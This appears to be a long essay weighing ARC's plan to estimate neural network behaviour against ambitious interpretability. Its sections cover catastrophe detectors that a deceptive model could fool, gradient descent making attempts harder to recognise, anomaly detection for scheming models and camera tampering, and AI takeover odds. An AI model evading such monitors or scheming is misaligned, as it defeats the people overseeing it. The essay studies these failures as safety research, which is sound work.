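Together these two neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. For the sequence above, the rules give:

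| Input | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Neurons 6 and 7 build on this running maximum:

- new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x), the running maximum minus the latest input
- new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x), the same but leaving out the input before the latest

After the third input, 0.8, neuron 7 holds 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, so the largest number remaining is 0.8, and neuron 6 holds 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The difference between the two values shows that the number left out was the largest. Neuron 1 combines these four neurons to leave out the input one step further back.

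Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task. With ten inputs, nine of the ten maximums equal the largest number, and the one that leaves out the largest number equals the second-largest, if that number is positive. Hilton reports that a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons can form all ten and reaches 99% accuracy.

The researchers worked out from the weights what five of the 16 neurons compute, and used this to design a working network by hand. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they do not separate into small groups as those five do. The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, which has six more. Their descriptions are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated.

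### Why features are not yet an estimate

The two networks' accuracies show how much is missing. The hand-built network is wrong 1% of the time and the trained one 4.7%, so using the hand-built network's accuracy to estimate the trained network's gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Sampling about 33 runs of the trained network would give an equally good estimate.

Most of the trained network's mistakes must therefore come from its differences from the tidy design. An estimate would have to predict how often the approximation errors in each neuron, carried through up to ten steps, push the wrong position's score above the right position's score. It would also have to cover sequences with fewer than two positive numbers, for which a leave-one-out maximum is 0 instead of the second-largest number. These make up 11 in 1,024 sequences, or about 1.1%, which is large compared with a 4.7% error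 rate.

ARC has managed this step for another small trained network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Their proof that checked every input gave the tightest bound but was very long. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, because a proof has to allow for the worst way small errors could combine. ARC based its estimate on a similar analysis but approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and got much closer to the true accuracy. The 432-parameter network needs something similar, for neurons whose role nobody has worked out.

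Training against an estimate of the network's error rate requires the missing part of the explanation, because a developer would need the estimate's slope with respect to each of the 432 weights. Knowing that neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input doesn't provide those slopes. That description might remain roughly true even if a small change in the weights made the network much less accurate. Features can still predict particular failures, as the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model did, but a training penalty has to respond to failures that nobody has thought of.

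The unexplained neurons also make obfuscation possible, because a penalty measured only in the five neurons that ARC understands could push an unwanted behaviour into the other 11.

Hilton's challenge is to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does. To test whether a method really estimates the accuracy, he suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then measuring the method's squared error averaged over many noisy versions. A method that always returned 95.3% would fail this test. A better test, which takes more compute, is to average over networks trained from different random seeds. AlgZoo includes five of these with the same architecture.

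He expects a solution to both search for features and use symmetries, mostly automatically. He calls this a formidable research challenge and says that even matching sampling would be a major breakthrough.

### What readers have found

Two readers took up the network in the comments on Hilton's post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals they receive from the rest of the hidden state are close to a simple formula,

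a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those signals, though nearer 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader called this "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards, having only partly traced the formula to the weights and not yet examined the other neurons. The reader also did not know how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

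Martin Keane went further and published his code. He found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy. He also found that the hidden state encodes the position of the second-largest number as an angle that turns with each step, tracing a spiral, and that the output weights convert this angle into scores. A smaller correction separates cases where the largest number came first from cases where it came second.

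The most promising part of his analysis deals with the ReLUs, which make the network hard to analyse. Once the positions of the two largest numbers are fixed, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable. Each step then becomes ordinary matrix multiplication, and the steps after both numbers have appeared combine into a single matrix. Each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, giving 90 in all, far fewer than the conceivable patterns of active neurons. When the largest number comes first, three directions in the hidden state explain 94% to 98% of the variation in the scores.

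A reply in the thread asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He posted more analysis but was not sure that he had done what was asked. His formula for the final hidden state uses only the two largest inputs, and he found that the network made no mistakes when he set the other eight to zero. This suggests that the analysis still lacks an account of how those eight inputs cause the 4.7% error rate, which an estimate has to predict.

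A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reported an exact solution, computed from the weights, that gives an accuracy of 0.953019 and matches sampling to every digit. The code is private, so this cannot count as meeting the challenge. The exact match also calls for caution, because sampling would need more than 100 billion runs to settle the sixth decimal place. The calculation may have used the same sampled inputs as the check.

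As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that meets the challenge. The Alignment Research Center's blog posts since AlgZoo cover other topics, such as random networks and the wider research agenda. The White-Box Estimation Challenge doesn't address this problem either, because its networks are untrained.

### Whether the test is fair to interpretability

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire reported much more encouraging results for large models. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share that did to between 99% and 100%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as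 an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

These results are compatible with ARC's failure because the two concern different questions. Tigges and colleagues test a description of a neuron, for example by using it to predict when that neuron will fire. Hilton asks how often the whole network is right. Descriptions of every neuron could pass tests like the first and still leave too much error to work out the network's accuracy.

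Goodfire's results cast some doubt on Hilton's claim that understanding AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. His reason is that language models can easily do the same tasks. But a large model might find the second-largest number with neurons that each do one clear job, whereas a network with only 16 neurons has to use almost all of them for several jobs. So the tiny network may be harder to understand, neuron for neuron, than a model a billion times its size. Even so, fully understanding the large model would require predicting how often it gets the task right, and nobody has made such a prediction from a language model's weights.

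Christiano accepts that the test counts against ARC as well. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us", and that he did not think any approach in mechanistic interpretability could handle them either. The claim about mechanistic interpretability is fair for the 432-parameter network but too strong for the whole collection, because Hilton fully explained the 10-parameter network using what he describes as relatively traditional interpretability. Christiano sees ARC's fairly precise definition of "explain" as an advantage, because it makes it obvious that the work is unfinished. He also says ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as the training process itself, a condition that a hand-made solution would not meet.

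## Objections to ARC's plan and its answers

Even if someone explained the 432-parameter network, ARC would still face problems that AlgZoo leaves out. Real models learn from data about the world, and someone has to decide what to penalise them for. David Matolcsi set out these problems in three posts in 2025. He worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed the plan was viable. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

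Matolcsi warns that he may misrepresent parts of the plan, because he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of it, thought about it. That is a reason for caution about his individual objections. But he had worked on the plan for more than a year, so his incomplete understanding also suggests that the plan was vague at the time. In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied in the comments on the first post that ARC by then had much clearer answers to most of the questions.

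### Facts that no analysis of the network can explain

The language model GPT-2 continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the weights. For anyone analysing the network, the pairing is an empirical regularity in the data, which an estimator can learn only from examples.

ARC therefore has to let its explanations take some facts for granted, and Matolcsi worried about where to stop. "The model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to" is also an observable pattern. An explanation that took it for granted would be useless, because in training the pattern holds for both network A, which is honest, and network B, which is honest only when tested. Matolcsi thought the project was most likely to fail here. He recalled that ARC's researchers often shelved their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical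 regularities.

In 2025 ARC still expected to accept some logical facts as brute facts, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was alarming. If researchers can accept the value of a queen without explanation, it is hard to see why they can't do the same with a model's honesty. ARC has since dropped the idea and now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as one chess program playing another. In that case, the estimator should be able to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning.

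Empirical regularities then matter only when the inputs come from the world. ARC would learn facts about the data, preferring simpler ones, then take them as given and deduce the model's behaviour from them. Christiano thinks this preference removes the need to separate facts about the data from facts about the model by hand. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of the weights, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. Treating it as a fact about the data would mean assuming that the world generates inputs at random and discards every one on which this particular model would misbehave. No ordinary learning method would select such a hypothesis.

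This is a good answer to the problem as Matolcsi stated it, but the hypothesis is complicated only if it has to include a description of the model, a condition Christiano does not discuss. The estimator already has the weights, so if facts about the data can refer to them, "discard the inputs on which this network misbehaves" becomes a simple fact. ARC would need to learn about the data in a way that rules this out.

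Matolcsi's third post, *Low probability estimation*, describes a harder case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these extremes occurs in two prompts out of 10,000. If the three always occurred together, they would coincide 25 million times as often as if they were independent. The actual probability of misbehavior depends on how people write, and we can't work it out from the weights unless the model has learned about the correlation.

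According to Matolcsi, ARC held that the estimator only has to know such things "as well as the model does". He considered this reasonable, but it would not help a developer predict everyday misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often something will trigger it. After a year of trying, he still couldn't explain what the phrase meant.

Christiano proposes a more definite version, in which ARC would learn every fact about the environment that it needs to predict the model's loss. Since the model learned by lowering that loss, he expects these facts to include everything it could have learned about the environment. This gives ARC something to compute, but nobody has tried it. He thinks ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in well-defined settings, and that it makes sense to attempt the harder part first. Another ARC researcher told Matolcsi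 in 2025 that a formal framework for explanations would be valuable even without the full plan, but later conceded that any realistic use in alignment would involve empirical regularities.

### Whether everything else has an explanation

A promise to explain everything computational relies heavily on the no-coincidence principle, ARC's belief that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. Matolcsi doubts the principle and gives the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult case for it. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but ARC had not found a simple argument for it.

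The obvious heuristic argument wrongly predicts that no 100-by-100 Hadamard matrix exists. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half of their positions about 8% of the time. If the 4,950 pairs of rows in a table were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible tables would be about 2⁻⁸'⁰⁰⁰, yet mathematicians know how to construct one. Algebra explains why that construction works, but ARC would need a reason that covers every multiple of four, unless the conjecture is false. Matolcsi's example is a problem for the general principle, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, which might all have good explanations even if some statements in pure mathematics do not.

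A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected more broadly that the plan was a bet on P = NP, the claim that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few computer scientists believe this. The reply was that the plan might well fail, but for reasons unrelated to P = NP.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a fuller answer. ARC accepts that nobody can accurately estimate the average output of every function that is quick to compute. To illustrate what might still be possible, it uses logical formulas made of clauses, each of which fails only when three particular variables all have the wrong values. A random setting of the variables satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses of a 100-clause formula as independent gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, as the chance of satisfying them all. This estimate is right on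 average for formulas chosen at random.

A training process might choose a formula that is much easier to satisfy. Suppose that one variable appears in 20 clauses and setting it to "true" satisfies all of them. Accounting for this makes the estimate about seven times as high. An explaining algorithm that ran alongside training, as ARC plans, might collect the information that training used to select the formula. The complexity results are about arbitrary functions, so they do not rule out such an algorithm, but they do not help ARC build one either.

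### A search that runs out of budget

Even if explanations exist, a search for them could waste compute. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewarded such connections might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation. In 2025 ARC hoped to find a measure of explanation quality that would make the search cover the important things first, but Matolcsi knew of no good plan for designing one.

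One commenter was more hopeful because gradient descent already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, it learns to memorise a president's name but to look for a general rule about falling fruit, without being told which to do. A suitable loss for explanations might do the same. Someone replied that gradient descent can succeed without ruling out scheming, whereas the search for explanations has to expose scheming even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance. That is a strong objection, because network B performs as well as network A in training.

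Christiano's answer is to stop choosing what to explain. ARC now wants the advice to cover all of a network's learned structure and leaves the unstructured details to the estimator. If the model stores its facts about apples and the Moon separately, the advice presumably can too.

This removes the need to rank explanations but makes the task larger. Under the earlier plan, an explanation could leave out most of the network and still expose deception, but now ARC can be confident of exposing it only if the advice leaves out almost nothing. If the advice for a trillion-weight network missed just 0.1% of the learned structure, the missing part could involve a billion weights, enough for a mechanism that recognises tests. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. He also says that a version of the old problem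 returns for the outside world, because ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn.

Matolcsi raised a practical difficulty that the reply does not address. ARC wants to gather advice from the start of training, but a company might only be fine-tuning a base model it trained years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch, and Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan. A company that kept its data and random seeds might be able to repeat the original training, but it would have to pay for the computing again.

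### Tools, people and other AIs

A model that runs Python code gets many answers right because the interpreter works, and one that searches the web depends on what other people have written there. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could explain such a model's real success rate using only what the model had learned about the world. Christiano replies that ARC does want to explain the real success rate, and would learn facts such as "typing an expression into the calculator gives the right result" from data, like any other fact about the environment. This answer works for a calculator but less well for the web, which can change in ways that past data do not predict. Ordinary testing has the same limitation.

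Explanations that refer to goals are more troublesome. People expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. ARC's explanations will probably need steps that refer to goals too, since the world is full of agents. But in ARC's example of an AI that guards a diamond, the explanation "the AI's goal is for the cameras to show the diamond, and it is very competent" accounts for the camera image equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same ambiguity arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

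Christiano agrees that nobody could be sure whether the new AI was aligned, and he does not promise a solution, which limits what the plan is supposed to achieve. An aligned AI might fail to align its successor, just as it might fail at any hard task, and ARC would try to help it as it tries to help human researchers. Deliberate sabotage is a separate matter, and Michael Winer of ARC counts interfering with a newer model's training among the catastrophes whose probability the estimator should cover. Neither Christiano nor Winer explains how far an explanation can rely on other agents' goals before it hides the behaviour that ARC wants to find.

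### A detector that a clever model can fool

The estimator predicts how often a catastrophe detector will fire, so the plan can be no better than its detector. ARC wrote in 2024 that it did not know how to build a suitable one. Its default idea was for a trusted, weaker AI to examine the actions a stronger AI suggests. The weaker AI would have more time to think and could question the stronger one, run its own experiments and flag anything it did not understand.

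Let a be the share of inputs on which a model attempts a catastrophe, and c the chance that the detector recognises an attempt. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the detector fires is

p = a·c

ARC points out that c does not have to be large. Suppose network B attempts a takeover on one input in a thousand, and the detector recognises one attempt in a million. Then p is one in a billion for B, which is too small to find by sampling but still higher than for network A, which never attempts a takeover. A good enough estimator could tell the two networks apart.

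This fails if the detector can never recognise some attempts. A deceptive model that knew about them could cause a catastrophe while appearing benign. False alarms are also a problem, because some harmless actions might fool the detector, just as pictures designed to fool image classifiers sometimes lead them to make absurd mistakes. If A caused a false alarm on one input in a million, the one-in-a-billion signal from B would be negligible.

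Training adds another danger, because gradient descent can lower p either by making the model attempt fewer catastrophes, which reduces a, or by making the attempts harder to recognise, which reduces c. Even a perfect estimator would not prevent the second, because p really would be falling. To make the detector more robust, ARC plans to find out whether an action looked benign because it was benign or because the model had chosen it to look that way. It hopes to do this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not yet work.

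A good detector would also need the right inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi doubts that an attacker could describe a realistic range of inputs likely to cause misbehaviour without being able to name one. He also considers the model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. If the attacker's distribution picked 1,024-bit primes at random, each pick would have around a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of being a correct factor, and any penalty based on so small a probability would be smaller than the estimator's errors. ARC hopes to describe such inputs without producing them, which would avoid the tiny probability because the description could specify the correct factors. But the estimator would then have to work out what the model does with numbers that nobody can supply, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for how it could.

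### Deciding what to penalise

Even if the detector could recognise whatever people asked it to, they would still have to decide what to ask for. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that even a complete account of a model's computation could not settle this. Whether an employee has done what a manager intended depends on why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the result affected other people and whether there was time to ask. Many of these facts lie outside the employee's head, and for an AI they would lie outside the weights. Researchers can also simplify a complete account in many ways, and its completeness does not determine which simplification preserves the morally important distinctions.

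The commenter is right about this, but ARC does not need the explanation to make that choice. People make it when they define the detector, or when they ask how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong after an investigation. The commenter accepts that mechanistic methods could provide strong assurance about narrower properties, such as a system never taking an irreversible action without confirmation. The remaining dispute is about how much of the danger such properties cover. These properties seem better suited to preventing a coup than manipulation, because the difference between persuading and manipulating someone depends on the context that the commenter describes.

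Christiano answered a related question from another reader by dividing the work into phases. ARC is currently working on computational phenomena, which have exact definitions. Next it will turn to observable phenomena that are straightforward to define. It will then face the philosophical difficulty of pointing to things that have no good definition available, such as the presence of a diamond. Christiano would like to define the diamond's presence as whatever property causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

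The reader was not fully satisfied with this reply, because it postpones the problem. A mechanism that reliably detects something labelled "diamond" might be tracking pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who labelled the data. The reader had seen something similar on a small scale, with a probe that detected a logical property well when the statements were in one format but did little better than chance when the same content was in another.

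ARC's Winer describes two broad choices of target for an AI. It could defer to what its user decides later, or act on its best guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want. He favours a modest form of the second, in which the AI helps the user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves the hard questions to the user's future self. But an AI can also win the user's later approval by influencing the user. Winer regards separating real improvements from this kind of influence as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve. He suspects they could, if they work at all, but does not expect to be able to test any method for years.

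### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a way to use explanations without first defining a diamond. Developers would collect cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it really is in the vault, and find an explanation for why the model predicts that picture. In a new case, they would check whether the same explanation still applied. If a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, the cameras would show the same picture for a different reason.

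ARC hoped to catch deceptive alignment in the same way. In training, B's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, that decision changes. If developers could detect the change, they could temporarily shut the model down and retrain it on that case, although in some situations the shutdown might come too late.

Roughly, ARC's proposed test flags a new case if the diamond appears safe for a reason that might be bad. Suppose that in 90% of training cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because the AI stopped a thief, and in 0.05% because of undetected tampering. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe bad reasons account for at most 0.1% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% could be the complete set of good ones. "Nobody tried" and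 "the AI stopped a thief" together cover 99.95%, so tampering might be bad, and the test flags any new case that depends on it. Without "the AI stopped a thief", the other reasons cover only 90.05%, so that reason must be good and the test accepts a successful defence. But if the AI had stopped thieves in only 0.01% of training cases, the other reasons would cover enough cases without it, and the test would flag a real defence as suspicious.

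*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in Matolcsi's series, gives another example of such a false alarm. A thief uses a swarm of nanobots to lift the diamond, the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to say whether the diamond is still there "for the usual reason". Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar drill would cause a false alarm, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. Without a working algorithm, he wasn't sure they really disagreed.

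ARC's proposed remedy relies on a difference between protecting the diamond and faking the evidence. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate both monitor the diamond. Deleting half the actions from an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the camera and the plate will still agree, whereas doing the same to a tampering plan may leave the camera showing a diamond while the plate registers nothing.

Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets to check, though he expects an efficient search could manage this. An AI that hires someone to do the tampering is harder to catch, because carrying out only half of its plan might mean the person never gets hired. An honest AI could also be wrongly flagged. If a thief attacks both sensors and the AI defends them, half of its defence leaves one sensor working and the other compromised, so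 the two disagree. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also sees little connection between deleting actions and the explanations ARC was trying to build.

ARC often studied an easier version called safe distillation, which avoids having to define an anomaly. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and the goal is to detect, without running T, when U's answer differs from the one T would give. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible, because two models can agree without computing their answers in similar ways. For example, a chess network may often choose the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but the network's activations need not correspond to any part of that search.

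His more serious doubt is about deceptive alignment. A scheming model might behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. The betrayal is not an anomaly if the definition of "the usual reason" is broad enough to include this, but a narrower definition makes false alarms more likely. ARC's 2022 account used the narrower definition by treating the decision to be honest as a separate mechanism, and it is not clear that a real network would have one.

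Experiments have so far given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on language models that behave unusually in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the techniques might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

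ARC's Winer is blunter than Matolcsi, writing that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models get a low loss, and Winer lists it as an optional part of the plan. It would be optional if ARC had a detector that models could not learn to fool. But ARC's published plan for making its detector robust depends on mechanistic anomaly detection, so for now ARC needs either this method or a replacement.

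## Which programme is likelier to succeed

Neither programme has a tool that a developer could safely put in the loss of a large language model. To succeed, a programme would have to build such a tool before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and training on its output would have to make the model safer rather than better at evading the tool. The table compares what each programme has done so far and what it plans.

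| Question | Ambitious interpretability | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand the explanation? | People, perhaps with AI assistants | An algorithm |
| What counts as done? | No agreed definition; researchers try to pass stricter tests of faithfulness | An estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same computation, made without generalising from samples |
| How does the tool keep up with training? | Researchers repeat the analysis | Software gathers advice during training, but nobody has built it |
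| What does it cost? | For OpenAI's sparse models, 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones | As a target, about twice the computation of ordinary training |
| What is the largest trained network it has handled? | Production language models in part; nothing of useful size in full | Small language models in part; 32 weights more or less in full |
| What happens when training optimises against it? | Nobody has tried it with circuits; results with probes vary | Tests on very small networks, none with a hidden danger |
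| How soon would failure show? | No stated date | Perhaps within 6 to 12 months |

Relying on human readers is less of a problem for a finished model than for one in training. Suppose a readable account of a trillion-weight model took up a thousandth of a bit per weight. At ten bits a word, it would run to 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need a little over three years, so a team could manage it. But the weights change at every step of training, and no team could reread the account each time. ARC's advice might be far longer, up to a trillion numbers, but nobody would have to read it.

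ARC has the more precise standard for success. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that researchers can measure progress well without a watertight definition of full understanding. One test Gao favours replaces a model's real activations with the ones a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. This tests the explanation only on inputs researchers can supply, whereas ARC also wants to know about inputs they can't. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and its public contest showed that scoring accuracy alone can reward clever sampling. Interpretability researchers could also use ARC's standard. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presented the estimation problem partly for interpretability researchers who want better ways to evaluate their methods.

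OpenAI's compute figure comes from models it has trained, while ARC's is only what it hopes to achieve. ARC's figure also covers only the gathering of advice. If each training step used 10,000 inputs, and the developer wanted an estimate at every step with a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the estimator could use as much computation as 10,000 forward passes. Calculating the estimate and its gradient would take about as much computation as the training step itself, bringing the total to about three times that of ordinary training. That would still be far less than a sparse model requires, and the developer could reduce it by estimating less often.

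A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether ARC's plan would still work for AI systems that keep learning after deployment, and Christiano did not answer. ARC's approach would need new advice for as long as people used such a system, and interpretability's readable account of the system would need constant revision too.

### The odds people have given

Christiano, who has given the most detailed odds, thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, even when the models learned from real-world data. The explanations would also have to support estimates that answer questions sampling can't.

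He says the plan depends mainly on two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable.

Christiano runs ARC and was recruiting for it in the same post, so he has a reason to be generous. David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, recalls that people there usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. He puts it at about 0%. He admits this might sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, even a small chance would have been a reason to stay. Whether people stay tends to depend on whether they believe in the plan, so neither those who stayed nor those who left are a fair sample.

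Christiano's 10% estimate is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi remembers, even though ARC has since learned to beat sampling on some random networks. However, Christiano's estimate includes a deadline, and his colleagues' estimates may not have included one.

He also gave it before ARC announced a counterexample in December 2026. In a footnote, he had written that ARC believed mechanistic estimates always improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does. The counterexample makes this very likely false, although the matching sampling principle still stands.

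Leading researchers in ambitious interpretability have been vaguer about its chances. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives no number. Amodei runs Anthropic, which works on the problem. He compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI model and thinks the field has "a real chance of success", which could mean 10% or 60%.

Neel Nanda's view is more informative because he once pursued the ambitious goal himself. Early in his career, he studied a network's weights to work out how it did modular addition, and found an unexpectedly elegant algorithm based on Fourier transforms. This made him hope that researchers could understand everything important in a model. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said he had gone from seeing "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a medium-sized one. He could not see a realistic way to understand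 enough of a model to rule out deception. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda also thinks the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI.

Nanda now leads a team that has moved to other work, so he has an interest in ambitious interpretability looking unpromising. But his team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't rule out success with enough time and investment. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he didn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive. His doubt is relevant to ARC's approach too, although ARC promises estimates rather than guarantees.

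Only Christiano compares the two programmes directly, and he considers ARC's "significantly more likely" to succeed. He has not given a figure for ambitious interpretability, but if the phrase means at least twice as likely, his estimate of its chance of success would be 5% or lower.

### What the odds imply

Christiano guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that is independent of ARC's 10% chance of success, the chance that the world needs ARC's method and has it is 2–3%.

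ARC's chance of success may depend on whether existing methods fail. Models on which existing methods fail might also be unusually hard to explain. If ARC had only a 5% chance of success in those cases, the chance that existing methods fail and ARC succeeds would be 1–1.5%. An early and obvious failure of existing methods could instead raise ARC's chance of success by bringing it more money and researchers.

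Christiano himself estimates ARC's value at less than 2–3 percentage points. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, including some smaller benefits besides the main plan. The difference makes sense, because existing methods could break down without leading to a takeover, and somebody else might find a solution later. He adds that developers could use existing methods much better than they do, and that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In the other 70–80% of cases, the danger comes from developers applying workable methods badly.

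Christiano's odds also suggest that the rest of the plan, including handling real data, building the estimators and finishing in time, may be a bigger obstacle than either of his big bets. Suppose "very likely" means 95% and "less than 50-50" means 40%. Both bets then succeed 38% of the time, so an overall chance of 10% means that everything else goes right in about 26% of those cases (0.10/0.38). The second bet would be the bigger obstacle only if he put its chance below about 32%.

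Which programme is likelier to succeed probably depends in large part on how much time there is. Christiano thinks even a successful effort to slow AI down would probably delay it by months or years, not decades, and that a four-year delay is less likely than not.

He also expects that if ARC fails, it has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose 40% of the possible failures would become clear within a year. ARC would then have a 36% chance of learning in that year that its plan doesn't work (0.9 × 0.4). If the year passed without such news, the chance of success should rise from 10% to about 16% (0.10/0.64). This assumes that ARC would recognise the failure. Michael Winer's warning sign, continued failure to find good toy examples of learned structure, is useful but has no deadline.

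Ambitious interpretability gives less warning of failure. A commenter on Gao's post argued that a "promising" research agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. By that standard, a disappointing year is weak evidence of failure. Nanda's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and cares most about the next two to five, which helps explain why the team gave up a goal that Gao still pursues.

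### Whether automated research favours one side

In 2026 AI became good at mathematics before it became good at everything else, and ARC's work includes more mathematical problems it could help with than interpretability does. As Williams reported, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and an OpenAI model found the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture. ARC can state many of its questions about random networks precisely and have software score the answers, so an AI system could propose thousands of estimators and keep the best.

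AI progress could speed up ARC's research, but it also brings the deadline closer. If AI doubled the speed of ARC's research but cut the time left from four years to two, ARC would get no more done. ARC gains only if AI becomes useful for its research before AI becomes dangerous, and early strength in mathematics makes that more likely.

However, much of ARC's remaining work is hard to state as a mathematical problem. Its researchers don't yet know what form the advice should take, and automated search can't score answers to an imprecise question. A search that rewards accuracy may also find another clever way of sampling. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions quickly enough to trust them, so he argues for doing the conceptual work now. ARC's researchers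 already rely heavily on AI, and the organisation is hiring an "automation lead" to build better tools and secure access to models and computing power.

Ambitious interpretability needs more routine labour, which AI agents can supply. Nanda's team says researchers have already made some investigations systematic enough for agents to do. OpenAI's researchers spent about a day interpreting each circuit they studied by hand. If a large model had a million such circuits, one person working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years, while ten thousand agents working ten times as fast would need ten days. That might be quick enough to examine a finished model, but not to update the explanation after every training step.

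More labour won't make bad explanations better. Jacob Drori's pruning search found a convincing circuit for a task the model had never learned, and agents could produce false explanations like this in huge numbers. Agents would need a strict test to discard these explanations, and existing methods still fail the strictest tests. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, considers automating alignment research especially important but also examines how it can fail. One danger is that the AI doing the research could be misaligned. Researchers can check its work on behaviour they can sample, but not on the rare cases that worry them most.

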